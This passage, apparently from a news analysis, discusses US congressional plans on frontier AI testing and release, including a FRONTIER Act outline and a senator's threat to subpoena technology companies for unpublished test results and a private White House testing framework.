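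These are intentions, and most do not concern how companies test or release frontier models. Lori Trahan's outline for the FRONTIER Act is still the most detailed proposal on testing and release, and no incoming committee chair seems to have published a comparable one. Cato expects agreement with the White House to be easier on narrower issues, such as privacy, surveillance and children's use of chatbots.

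Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts said that technology executives would have to plant new forests for all the subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. This threat needs the least agreement to carry out, because a committee majority can normally issue a subpoena without sixty votes in the Senate or the president's signature. The committee could ask the companies for unpublished test results, and ask officials for the testing framework that the White House has kept private. Officials could refuse, though, and a court fight might last longer than the new Congress.
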